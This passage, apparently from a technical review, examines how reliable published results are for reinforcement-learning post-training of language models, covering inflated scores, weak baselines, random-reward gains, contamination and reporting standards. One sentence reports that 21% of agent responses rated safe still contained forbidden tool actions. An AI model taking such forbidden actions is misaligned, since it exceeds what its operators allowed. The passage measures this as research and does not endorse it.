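| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 38.5 | 37.0 |
| Nemotron-Research-1.5B | 48.1 | 45.6 | not tested |
| AceReason-14B | 78.6 | 77.3 | not tested |
| DAPO-32B | 50.0 | 51.6 | not tested |

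Six of the seven reported scores were higher than the re-tested scores, but the two for the largest models were close to them. Both were averages, over 64 answers for AceReason and 32 for DAPO. Averaging does not guarantee that a score will hold up, since Polaris also reported an average over 32 answers and still scored 6 points lower when re-tested.

Open-RS3's reported 46.7% is 14 of 30 questions, so it may come from a single pass through the test. Even then, luck in decoding alone probably doesn't explain the score, because it is more than three standard deviations above what either team measured. With the teams' measurements in place of the reported score, the model's advantage over R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7%, shrinks from 18 points to one or two.

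Re-tested scores were sometimes higher than the reported ones. Nemotron-Research-1.5B scored 8.7 points lower than reported on Minerva but 6.4 points higher on AMC 2023. Tu and colleagues warn that some sources used different metrics and sampling settings, so they treat the gaps as evidence that scores depend on the set-up. Their comparison also leaves out the models as they were before RL, so by itself it cannot show how much any model gained from RL.

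A score can also rise because a model stops declining to answer. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, while a model of the same size trained with RL left only 63. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% for the Instruct model and 17.1% for the RL model. A model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left only 76 unanswered, so RL was not the only way to cause this change. With the much larger DeepSeek models, accuracy on the questions that both attempted improved from 27.5% for V3 to 34.6% for R1.

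### How good was the starting model?

A gain is the difference between two scores, so a paper can overstate it by scoring the starting model too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's 2025 post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the starting models' scores in seven widely shared papers with Qwen's official figures or Hochlehnert's. In most of the papers these scores were much too low, and in several the trained model did worse than a properly tested starting model.

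Their first example is Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones. They measured 49.4% for the untrained model on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert's team measured 64.3%. The choice of baseline changes the result considerably:

| Reward used in training | MATH-500 after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
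| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| A common wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Answer in the required format | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

A reader of the post objected that the last column mixes two test set-ups. A better set-up might add 15 points to every model, with or without RL training, and the original gains would then be right. Settling this would require running both models under the same conditions. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but said that as far as they knew the papers had not released their checkpoints. Their main point was that if better test settings alone can raise a model's accuracy, it is doubtful that RL improved its reasoning.

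The objection is correct about what the comparison can prove, but other evidence suggests that a better set-up does not help all models equally. Hochlehnert's team tested base and RL-trained models under the same conditions and found gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH-500 from the same starting model. Those gains are close to the 14.2 in the table and about half of 29.1, although they came from different training runs.

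The untrained model's score also depends heavily on its prompt. Shao and colleagues raised it from 49.4% to 64.4% by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the Spurious Rewards team, reports a gain of 19.4 points from a prompt of meaningless placeholder text. That brings the untrained model to about 69%, within two points of the model trained on random rewards.

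The problem also affects work that tries to explain such results. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured 40.8% on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B before training, but the same model scored 64.6% in Hochlehnert's tests. After training with random rewards it reached 57.5%, which is 17 points above the paper's own baseline but 7 points below Hochlehnert's.

### A baseline weakened by software bugs

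Sometimes the weak baseline is a trained model. Several recent papers report that mixing SFT and RL in one training stage beats SFT alone or SFT followed by RL. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, traced much of that advantage to two bugs in the software used for SFT.

Both bugs concern how a program handles a batch of examples too large for the GPU's memory. The program splits the batch into smaller parts, calculates a gradient for each, adds the gradients together and updates the weights once. DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can save more GPU memory by keeping the data for this update in the computer's main memory. From September 2024, that option passed only the first part's gradient to the update, so with a batch split into eight parts, the model would have learned from one eighth of the examples.

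The other bug gave some tokens too much weight. The error on a batch should be averaged over all its tokens, but OpenRLHF averaged each part separately and then averaged the results. If one part has 100 tokens of solution text and another has 900, each token in the short part counts nine times as much as a token in the long one.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT with and without each fix, using three seeds every time. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks and one test of general knowledge:

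| Software used for SFT | Average score | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Gradients fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl, a separate program | 53.8 | 0.1 |

The gradient bug clearly caused most of the drop in scores. The averaging bug's effect of 0.6 to 0.8 points is too small to establish with three runs. The close match with verl is strong evidence that the repaired program works correctly.

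The bugs biased the comparisons because they affected only the SFT side. The mixed methods ran in verl, which does not use DeepSpeed, while at least some of their SFT baselines ran in the faulty software. The problem in the paper on SRFT, the strongest of the mixed methods, was instead that its SFT baseline used a learning rate ten times lower than the other baselines did. When Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline, it averaged 48.3, and with better settings it averaged 53.8.

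With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for SRFT. The SRFT score comes from its own paper, so this comparison has the same weakness as Chandak's. Limozin and colleagues re-ran two other mixed methods with one seed each. LUFFY scored 46.3 and ReLIFT 48.8, both below the 52.2 for SFT alone. LUFFY's own paper reported 50.1, so either that figure was too high or the reproduction was slightly worse.

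Extra computation does not explain the advantage. With the RL stage cut from 500 steps to 50 and a higher learning rate, the pipeline still scored 55.6 and used about half as much computation as LUFFY. On three tests outside mathematics, however, SRFT's reported average of 62.5 was higher than the full pipeline's 59.9. None of the papers tried a mixed method on a model that had already had proper SFT, so the study leaves open whether that would help.

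### Gains from random rewards

If random rewards can improve a model, a gain after RL does not show that the model learned from its rewards. Shao and colleagues found such gains mainly in Qwen models. Meta's Llama models and Ai2's OLMo models usually stayed the same or got worse when the rewards were random or wrong.

It is not obvious how random rewards can change a model in any consistent direction. GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so with random rewards the pushes to make a token more likely and less likely should cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to the cap on updates that GRPO inherited from PPO. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be a token's probability when the model generated the response, $\pi_{\text{new}}$ its probability after some updates, and $\epsilon$ the cap, here 0.2. The average push on the token is then proportional to

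$$\begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \pi_{\text{new}} < (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}} \\ 0 & \text{between the limits} \\ -1 & \text{if } \pi_{\text{new}} > (1+\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}} \end{cases}$$

Once a token's probability has risen by a fifth, the cap blocks further upward pushes but still allows downward ones. The reverse happens once it has fallen by a fifth. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and random updates can easily cross either one. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. The cap can therefore block downward pushes on this token but never upward ones, so the model's existing habits tend to grow stronger.

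An experiment supports this account. When the team removed the cap, random rewards brought no improvement on average over several seeds. Performance in individual runs still rose or fell sharply by chance, so a single run could have supported either conclusion.

Strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are useful. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without code were correct 35.0% of the time (the main text gives 28.0%). Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%. Outside the Qwen2.5-Math family, the models tested either never wrote code or did worse when they did.

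Code cannot be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with no reward for any response containing the word "python". As they had predicted, the gain from rewarding the required format disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained. They suggest that training also strengthens other useful habits, such as not repeating text. In their abstract, revised in February 2026, they warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any improvement in ability.

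### Had the models already seen the test?

Another possibility is that the model had memorised the test questions during pretraining and that RL merely made it easier to retrieve the answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this *contamination* by showing models the first part of a question and letting them continue. These are the percentages of questions for which a model, given the first 60%, reproduced the rest word for word:

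| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B must have seen many of the MATH-500 questions, because nobody could guess the exact wording of half of them. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. When Tu and colleagues repeated the test with the first 80% of each question, the model answered 58.0% of MATH-500 correctly and none of AIME 2025. Qwen models were no better than Llama at completing the text of a set of factual questions outside mathematics, so they are not simply better at guessing how questions end.

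A longer opening makes the test more likely to flag questions the model has not seen. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the questions exactly and Llama completed 10.0%, probably because so little text remained. The test can also miss contamination, since a model may have seen a question in different words.

Contamination fits the AIME results well. In Shao's experiments, random rewards raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points, but on AIME 2025 every reward except the one for correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. LIMR and Oat-Zero, whose gains also vanished on AIME 2025, started from the same model. But contamination does not explain every gain. On Minerva, where the test found almost no memorised questions, the three RL-trained versions of this model scored 30% to 35% in Hochlehnert's re-test, up from 17.3% before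 training. Learning the answer format may account for part of that gain.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then repeated the reward experiment on questions that could not have been in any model's training data. They used a program to generate arithmetic expressions from random numbers, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and these shrank as the expressions got longer. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model's performance collapse.

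They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical skill, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH-500. The experiment does not fully support this conclusion, because the new questions differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and the team had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that gives partial credit for a close answer. Random rewards might fail on such questions even if the model had never seen MATH-500.

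Wu, Wang and colleagues tested the explanation from the other side, by looking for tasks that a model had not memorised but could already do fairly well. They measured ability by pass@k. One such task, KOR-Bench Operation, asks the model to apply newly defined mathematical operations. On the puzzle tasks in the same study, both models were weak. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Accuracy (%) | Untrained | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Wrong answers rewarded |
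| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KOR-Bench Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| KOR-Bench Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| KOR-Bench Puzzle | 0.8 | 16.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

When given part of an Operation question, the model never reproduced the rest, yet training with random rewards nearly doubled its score. Such gains therefore do not require contamination. Wu, Wang and colleagues propose that the gains appear when training only brings out an ability the model already has.

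The rule has exceptions. Random rewards raised accuracy on SynLogic by 8.7 points, although the model was weak on that task. On KOR-Bench Counterfactual, which the paper classes as a task the models can do, rewarding wrong answers lowered the scores of both Qwen and Llama. The test settings may also explain part of the Operation result, because a reward for the required format alone raised the score by 10 points. A model that often produces the right answer but presents it badly will have a high pass@k and a low pass@1, and almost any training that improves the presentation will help.

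Later work has not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation explanation and traces memorisation to particular layers of the network. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also studies random rewards, using training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had not seen, but the model could still have seen the test questions.

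The table also contains some of the best evidence that RL can teach a model something. On the logic puzzles, where the untrained model nearly always failed, only correct rewards brought large gains. Better formatting or stronger habits can't easily explain the rise from 1.5% to 42.6%, because the other rewards would then have produced much of it too.

### Does SFT or RL generalise better?

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises better than RL, while Ma and colleagues found the opposite when they tried the MAYE scheme. The two studies compared different things:

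| | Ma and colleagues | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material for SFT | Textbook solutions to 5,000 illustrated problems | Long reasoning written by stronger models, often in large amounts |
| Starting models | The same for SFT and RL | Often different for SFT and RL |
| What they tested | Their own training runs | Checkpoints published by others |

The SFT data probably matters most. OpenThinker, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, up from 12.3% for its base model. That reasoning gave it information from a far more capable model, which RL on its own responses could not supply. Ma's textbook solutions contained no comparable information, and SFT on them made both models worse.

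R1-Distill-1.5B had already been trained with SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, so the small RL gains in Hochlehnert's table came on top of what SFT had achieved. They do not show that RL would have done worse than SFT from the same base model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also cite a drop in scores from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025, which they say was pronounced for RL models. But the two strongest SFT models in their table lost 12 to 13 points, more than DeepScaleR (6.7) or Open Reasoner Zero (4.0). The two years' questions may differ in difficulty, so each model's gain over its starting model in the same year is a better measure. DeepScaleR gained about 8 points in both years.

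Hochlehnert and colleagues' results favour SFT more clearly when models get more attempts at each problem. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model fell from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten, while the lead of s1.1, an SFT model, grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. They take the RL figures as evidence that RL does not reduce the variety of a model's answers, since the RL models rarely fell behind their starting models. The figures also fit Yue and colleagues' finding that RL makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, while imitating a stronger model lets it solve new ones.

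Limozin's experiment suggests that SFT and RL work well together. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 52.2 in mathematics after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and 57.0 after further training with RL on the same questions. The standard deviations over three complete repetitions were 0.2 and 0.3, so the gain is far too large to be explained by variation between random seeds. The average on the three tests outside mathematics rose from 52.4 to 59.9. Most of this increase came from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where the score rose from 24.6%, no better than guessing among four options, to 40.6%.

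## Which standards have been proposed for RL post-training, and how far are they followed?

Many of the problems found in re-tests came from choices that researchers could have controlled or at least disclosed, such as the baseline's prompt, the number of attempts and the software version. Some of the teams that ran the re-tests therefore also proposed rules for future papers.

### Rules for scoring a finished model

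Hochlehnert and colleagues ask researchers to standardise software and hardware. They released their tests in a Docker container, which packages a program with the exact versions of everything it depends on, and ran them on GPUs that anyone can rent. Based on their experiments with test settings, they recommend using at least ten random seeds on small benchmarks, the best temperature and top-p for each model, an output limit high enough for long answers, and the right chat template. They also ask researchers to report the standard deviation and release their code, prompts and model outputs.

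Another rule is that the program grading the answers should treat equivalent expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as the same answer. If a grader accepts only one form, RL can raise the score just by teaching the model to write answers in that form.

Researchers could follow all of these rules after training a single model. The ten seeds would then measure decoding variance but not training-seed variance.

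### Matched budgets and unanswered questions

Tu and colleagues propose a "minimum standard" for claims about RLVR. It would require a paper to state how many answers each model was allowed, plot accuracy against $k$ for the trained model and its baseline, and use at least three seeds. They do not say whether these are three training runs or three evaluations of one model.

Tu et al. also want both models to use the same decoding settings, whereas Hochlehnert et al. advise choosing them separately for each model. A shared temperature may suit only one of the models, for example if the trained model does best at 0.6 and the baseline at 1.0. But separate tuning favours whichever model the researchers tune more carefully. A paper could satisfy both rules by publishing curves at a shared setting and a second score at each model's best setting, chosen on separate questions.

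The standard also covers questions that a model leaves unanswered. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 30 right and declines the other 40. After training it answers all 100, getting the same 30 right plus 8 of the 40 it had declined. Its score rises from 30% to 38%, but its accuracy on the original 60 questions is still 50%, and the number of wrong answers has risen from 30 to 62. Tu and colleagues therefore require evaluations to report the number of unanswered questions and the accuracy on questions that the model attempted both before and after training.

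They also require a measure of *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To calculate the *expected calibration error* (ECE), researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets half right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence and gets a fifth right, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.36. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

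Tu and colleagues' test on factual questions gave these results:

| Model | Unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, RL | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
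| 32B, RL | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (RL) | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The number of unanswered questions fell sharply at every size, but calibration did not change consistently. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 72% for the 14-billion-parameter Instruct model and 78% for the RL model, but 77% for DeepSeek-V3 and only 66% for DeepSeek-R1. The SFT models were slightly worse calibrated than the RL models of the same size, so the table is not evidence that RL in particular harms calibration. It does support measuring calibration, because accuracy alone would not have revealed these differences.

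The count of unanswered questions includes every response from which the grading program could not extract an answer, so some of the drop may come from better formatting. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the count depends on the extraction rule.

### Judges and contamination

When a language model judges the answers, Tu and colleagues require at least one stress test, in which researchers grade the same outputs with several versions of the judge's prompt and report how much the scores vary. If a trained model leads by 2 points and rewording the judge's prompt changes scores by 3, the lead may come from that wording.

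For contamination, they require searching the training data for the test questions, where that data is available, and testing whether a model can complete partly shown questions. Every paper needs at least one benchmark that shows no sign of memorisation. Contaminated benchmarks may be included only as tests of memory.

Tu and colleagues did not fully meet this requirement themselves. They left out the training-data search because it needs access to the data and extra infrastructure. Few outside researchers could do this search for a model whose developer keeps its training data private, so in practice the rule often amounts to the completion test alone.

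According to an earlier part of the paper, the standard covers whether a model still follows instructions after training, either through the reward or in a separate test, but the proposal's list of requirements leaves this out.

### Publishing the rollouts

Under both proposals, researchers would disclose how they calculated a score. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, also want them to publish the rollouts behind the score, so that others can calculate it differently. A card contains the task, the model's outputs and tool calls, the results the environment returned, and any failures. It also contains the scoring rule and a list of what that rule ignores or excludes. If privacy or licensing prevents full publication, researchers note on the card what is missing and why.

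Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and evaluation. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped rollouts next to the main score. They counted one repository twice because two parts of it handle failures differently. Of the 51 entries, 31 dropped failures without a visible count, 11 included them in the score and 9 logged them elsewhere.

Such choices can also affect training. When the reward program crashes on a response, the RL library Verifiers gives that response zero reward, while TRL, another RL library, marks the reward as missing. For example, GRPO might sample 16 responses, of which 4 are right, 8 are wrong and 4 crash the reward program. If crashes count as zero, each right response gets an advantage of +1.73, and the wrong and crashed ones each get −0.58, although nobody knows whether the crashed ones were wrong. If the calculation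 leaves out the crashed responses, the right ones get +1.41 and the wrong ones −0.71. Two papers that both report "GRPO with a correctness reward" could therefore train their models differently.

To measure the effect on evaluation, Masters and colleagues took published outputs and changed only the scoring rule:

| Benchmark | What changed | Difference in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval (programming) | Evaluation program or answer extraction | 0.6 points |
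| GPQA (science questions) | Evaluation program or answer extraction | 1.0 points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rule or language-model judge | 4.2 points |
| τ-bench (tool use) | Check of the final database or of the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Pass mark above the median or gold medal | 20.9 points |

The largest difference is the least worrying, because readers can see that beating the median and winning gold are different achievements. The τ-bench result is stronger evidence because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent completed the task, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a smaller but more typical case, two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o differed by 15.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. One had submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for 4. When Masters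 and colleagues scored only the submitted solutions, the gap shrank to 13.3 points. These cases show that undisclosed rules can change a result, but not how often they have changed the conclusion of a published comparison.

Researchers can also use published rollouts to answer new questions. In one public dataset, 4,855 responses counted as safe because their text was harmless. Masters and colleagues checked the tool calls and found that 1,002 of these responses (21%) included a forbidden action. Rollouts from post-training would let readers calculate pass@$k$, compare two models question by question or apply a different definition of reflection without running the model again.

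Verma's (2026) handbook, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, describes a dispute that such records might have settled. Two evaluations of one search agent, each on a 500-question sample, scored it at 30.8% and 23.1%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and Verma reports that its cause is unresolved. With the rollouts and scoring rules from both evaluations, one could check whether the agent's answers or the grading differed.

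### The proposals side by side

The table compares these three proposals with the MAYE scheme. A dash means that a proposal has no explicit rule on the point.

| | MAYE scheme | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues | Masters and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training runs | Three | — | At least three seeds, type not stated | — |
| Evaluation seeds | — | At least ten on small benchmarks | At least three seeds, type not stated | — |
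| Training logs | Accuracy and response length | — | — | — |
| Checkpoint choice | Mean and maximum over all epochs | — | — | — |
| Held-out data | Validation and test sets | — | At least one uncontaminated test set | — |
| Behaviour | Reflection words and ratios | Qualitative analysis | Unanswered questions and calibration | Actions, tool calls and failures |
| Baselines | — | Best settings for each model | Same attempts and settings | — |
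| Contamination | — | — | Data search and completion test | — |
| Released records | — | Code, prompts and outputs | Dataset versions, prompts and filters | Rollouts, scoring rules and omissions |

The proposals overlap little. The three later ones deal almost entirely with how to score trained models, and only MAYE covers what happens during training. Ma and colleagues are also the only ones who clearly ask for repeated training, but they set no rules on contamination or fair treatment of the baseline. A paper could follow their scheme exactly and still compare its model with a badly prompted baseline on questions the model had memorised.

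None of the four tells researchers to fix the main metric and the rule for choosing a checkpoint before they see the results. In Verma's comparison of four ways to stabilise the training of a mixture-of-experts model, someone who chose the metric afterwards could have declared either of two methods the winner. COMBO had the best validation accuracy at step 40. GSPO had the highest training reward within 100 steps, and COMBO, which never completed the 100 steps, came last on that metric.

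### How many papers repeat their training?

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives the best available count of how many papers report repeated training. It surveys methods for *credit assignment*, which try to work out which parts of a long response or series of actions led to success. Of the 42 papers Zhang read in full, 10 (24%) reported repeated training, including 1 of 15 on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents, even though most papers on this topic claim that a new training method beats an old one.

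The 42 papers are not a random sample, even of work on credit assignment, so the figure is only a rough guide to RL post-training as a whole. The difference between reasoning and agents is also weak evidence, because one at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

A paper could meet every compulsory item in Zhang's own reporting checklist with only one training run. It must name its base model, define its metric exactly, give its total GPU-hours and include a baseline trained from the same model. A measure of variance, such as the standard deviation over three or more seeds, is only "recommended".

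Repeated decoding is more common. Hochlehnert's survey of published models includes ten trained with RL. For six of them, the developers averaged scores over at least 16 answers per question on AIME 2024, more than the ten later recommended.

Sharing code is common too, at least in machine learning generally. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check what accompanied 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Of these, 33% had code, data and model weights, 44% had code but no weights, and 13% had no code. The rest were not empirical or depended on unavailable material. Papers reported compute less often. Only 20 of 100 selected papers directly gave the GPU time required for their main result.

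### What repetition costs

Repeated decoding takes far less compute than repeated training. Sampling 64 answers to each of AIME's 30 questions produces 1,920 responses, less than a quarter of the number that DeepSeek's R1-Zero run generated in one of its 650 generation steps.

For repeated training, suppose researchers want to compare two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each run takes 600 GPU-hours, roughly what Zheng and colleagues' runs of that size needed. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the rate that Salunkhe and colleagues use for an H100, the comparison would cost:

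| Plan | Runs per method | GPU-hours for both methods | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Train each method once | 1 | 1,200 | $2,400 |
| Follow the MAYE scheme | 3 | 3,600 | $7,200 |
| Detect a 2-point gain if runs vary by 1 point | 6 | 7,200 | $14,400 |
| Detect a 2-point gain if runs vary by 5 points | 98 | 117,600 | $235,200 |

The last two rows assume 80% power and use the standard deviation between runs. A standard deviation of 1 point is typical of Zheng's 7-billion-parameter models, while Verma measured 5 points. The compute needed for a reliable comparison therefore depends as much on this standard deviation as on the compute per run, and researchers cannot know the standard deviation until they have repeated some runs.

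Larger models cost more per run but may need fewer runs. Zheng's 32-billion-parameter runs varied so little that three per method would be enough to detect a 2-point gain, which would take 66,000 GPU-hours and cost $132,000.

Reducing the variation between runs can save more than using cheaper hardware. In one of Verma's experiments, a model with its weights compressed to four bits varied a third as much between runs as the uncompressed version, which cut the number of runs needed per method from 56 to about 6. However, the uncompressed model might respond differently to the same training, so the results might not apply to it.

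Testing a claim on a smaller scale also saves compute. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim, often using a smaller model than the one in the paper's headline. Authors could similarly repeat a small version of their experiment and run the large one once, but they would have to assume that the small version's spread and gain also hold at the larger scale.

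AI agents could also do some of the re-testing. Salunkhe and colleagues gave each of four agents the 100 selected papers, a budget of GPU time and whatever the authors had released. The best agent reproduced 14 of 34 results when it had code, data and weights, and the best agent without code reproduced 5 of 33. Many failures came from the agents' mistakes, so these rates are weak evidence of how many papers were correct. Better agents would reduce the labour of re-testing but not the GPU-hours needed to repeat a training run.

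### Changing software and weak incentives

Limited resources do not fully explain the gaps in reporting, since naming the software version or counting failed rollouts takes almost no effort. Another obstacle is that models and software change quickly. Masters and colleagues point out that a new library version, numerical precision or tool interface can change an agent's behaviour before anybody repeats the experiment. Verma traced one failed reproduction to a change in a library. Training also crashed at the first step when Verma tried to move a search agent from Qwen3-4B to the newer Qwen3.5-4B, because the software did not properly support the new architecture.

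A fixed container like Hochlehnert's keeps old results repeatable, which solves part of this problem. But it may not run newer models, and once researchers update it, old and new scores are no longer strictly comparable. Researchers would have to re-test the important baselines with every update, which is practical for finished checkpoints but not for training runs.

Incentives probably matter too, although the evidence is indirect. Researchers pay for the extra runs, which will probably make their reported gain smaller or less certain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions after repeating their training with other seeds. A competing paper with a single lucky run would look stronger to a reader who compared only the headline scores.

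Repetition can also strengthen a claim. Verma rechecked earlier results using the power calculation and larger evaluations. A claim that four-bit compression did not reduce quality, based on one seed, was no longer supported. But there was stronger support than Verma had first stated for another claim, that a form of fine-tuning had made a model perform worse when it reasoned at length before answering.

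### When one run is enough

Verma argues that a single run is enough for some measurements. Verma's example is EAGLE-3, which speeds up text generation by having a small component propose several tokens ahead for the main model to accept or reject. Verma measured how many proposed tokens the main model accepts on average. The result varied little between prompts and by only 1.6 percentage points across temperatures, so Verma put the uncertainty at about 2 points in either direction without running a second seed.

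The argument works because the quantity is an average over many prompts for one fixed model. Each prompt is in effect a small repetition of the experiment, so resampling the prompts shows how much the average could vary. For the same reason, Verma accepts single runs for measurements of generation speed, provided they cover repeated batches.

This reasoning does not apply to a gain from training, because every answer comes from the same checkpoint. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three Greek models each answered 1,000 questions, yet one scored more than 7 points below the other two. Verma therefore rejects single runs as evidence of a 2-point accuracy gain or that a method trains stably.

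A single training run per method can support a claim about a very large effect if earlier experiments with a similar set-up have shown how much runs vary. If the standard deviation between runs is $s$, the difference between two single runs must exceed about $2.8s$ to be significant. For the Greek models, which had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the difference would have to exceed about 12 points. Using a standard deviation from another project is risky, because the few published estimates for language models differ by a factor of about ten.
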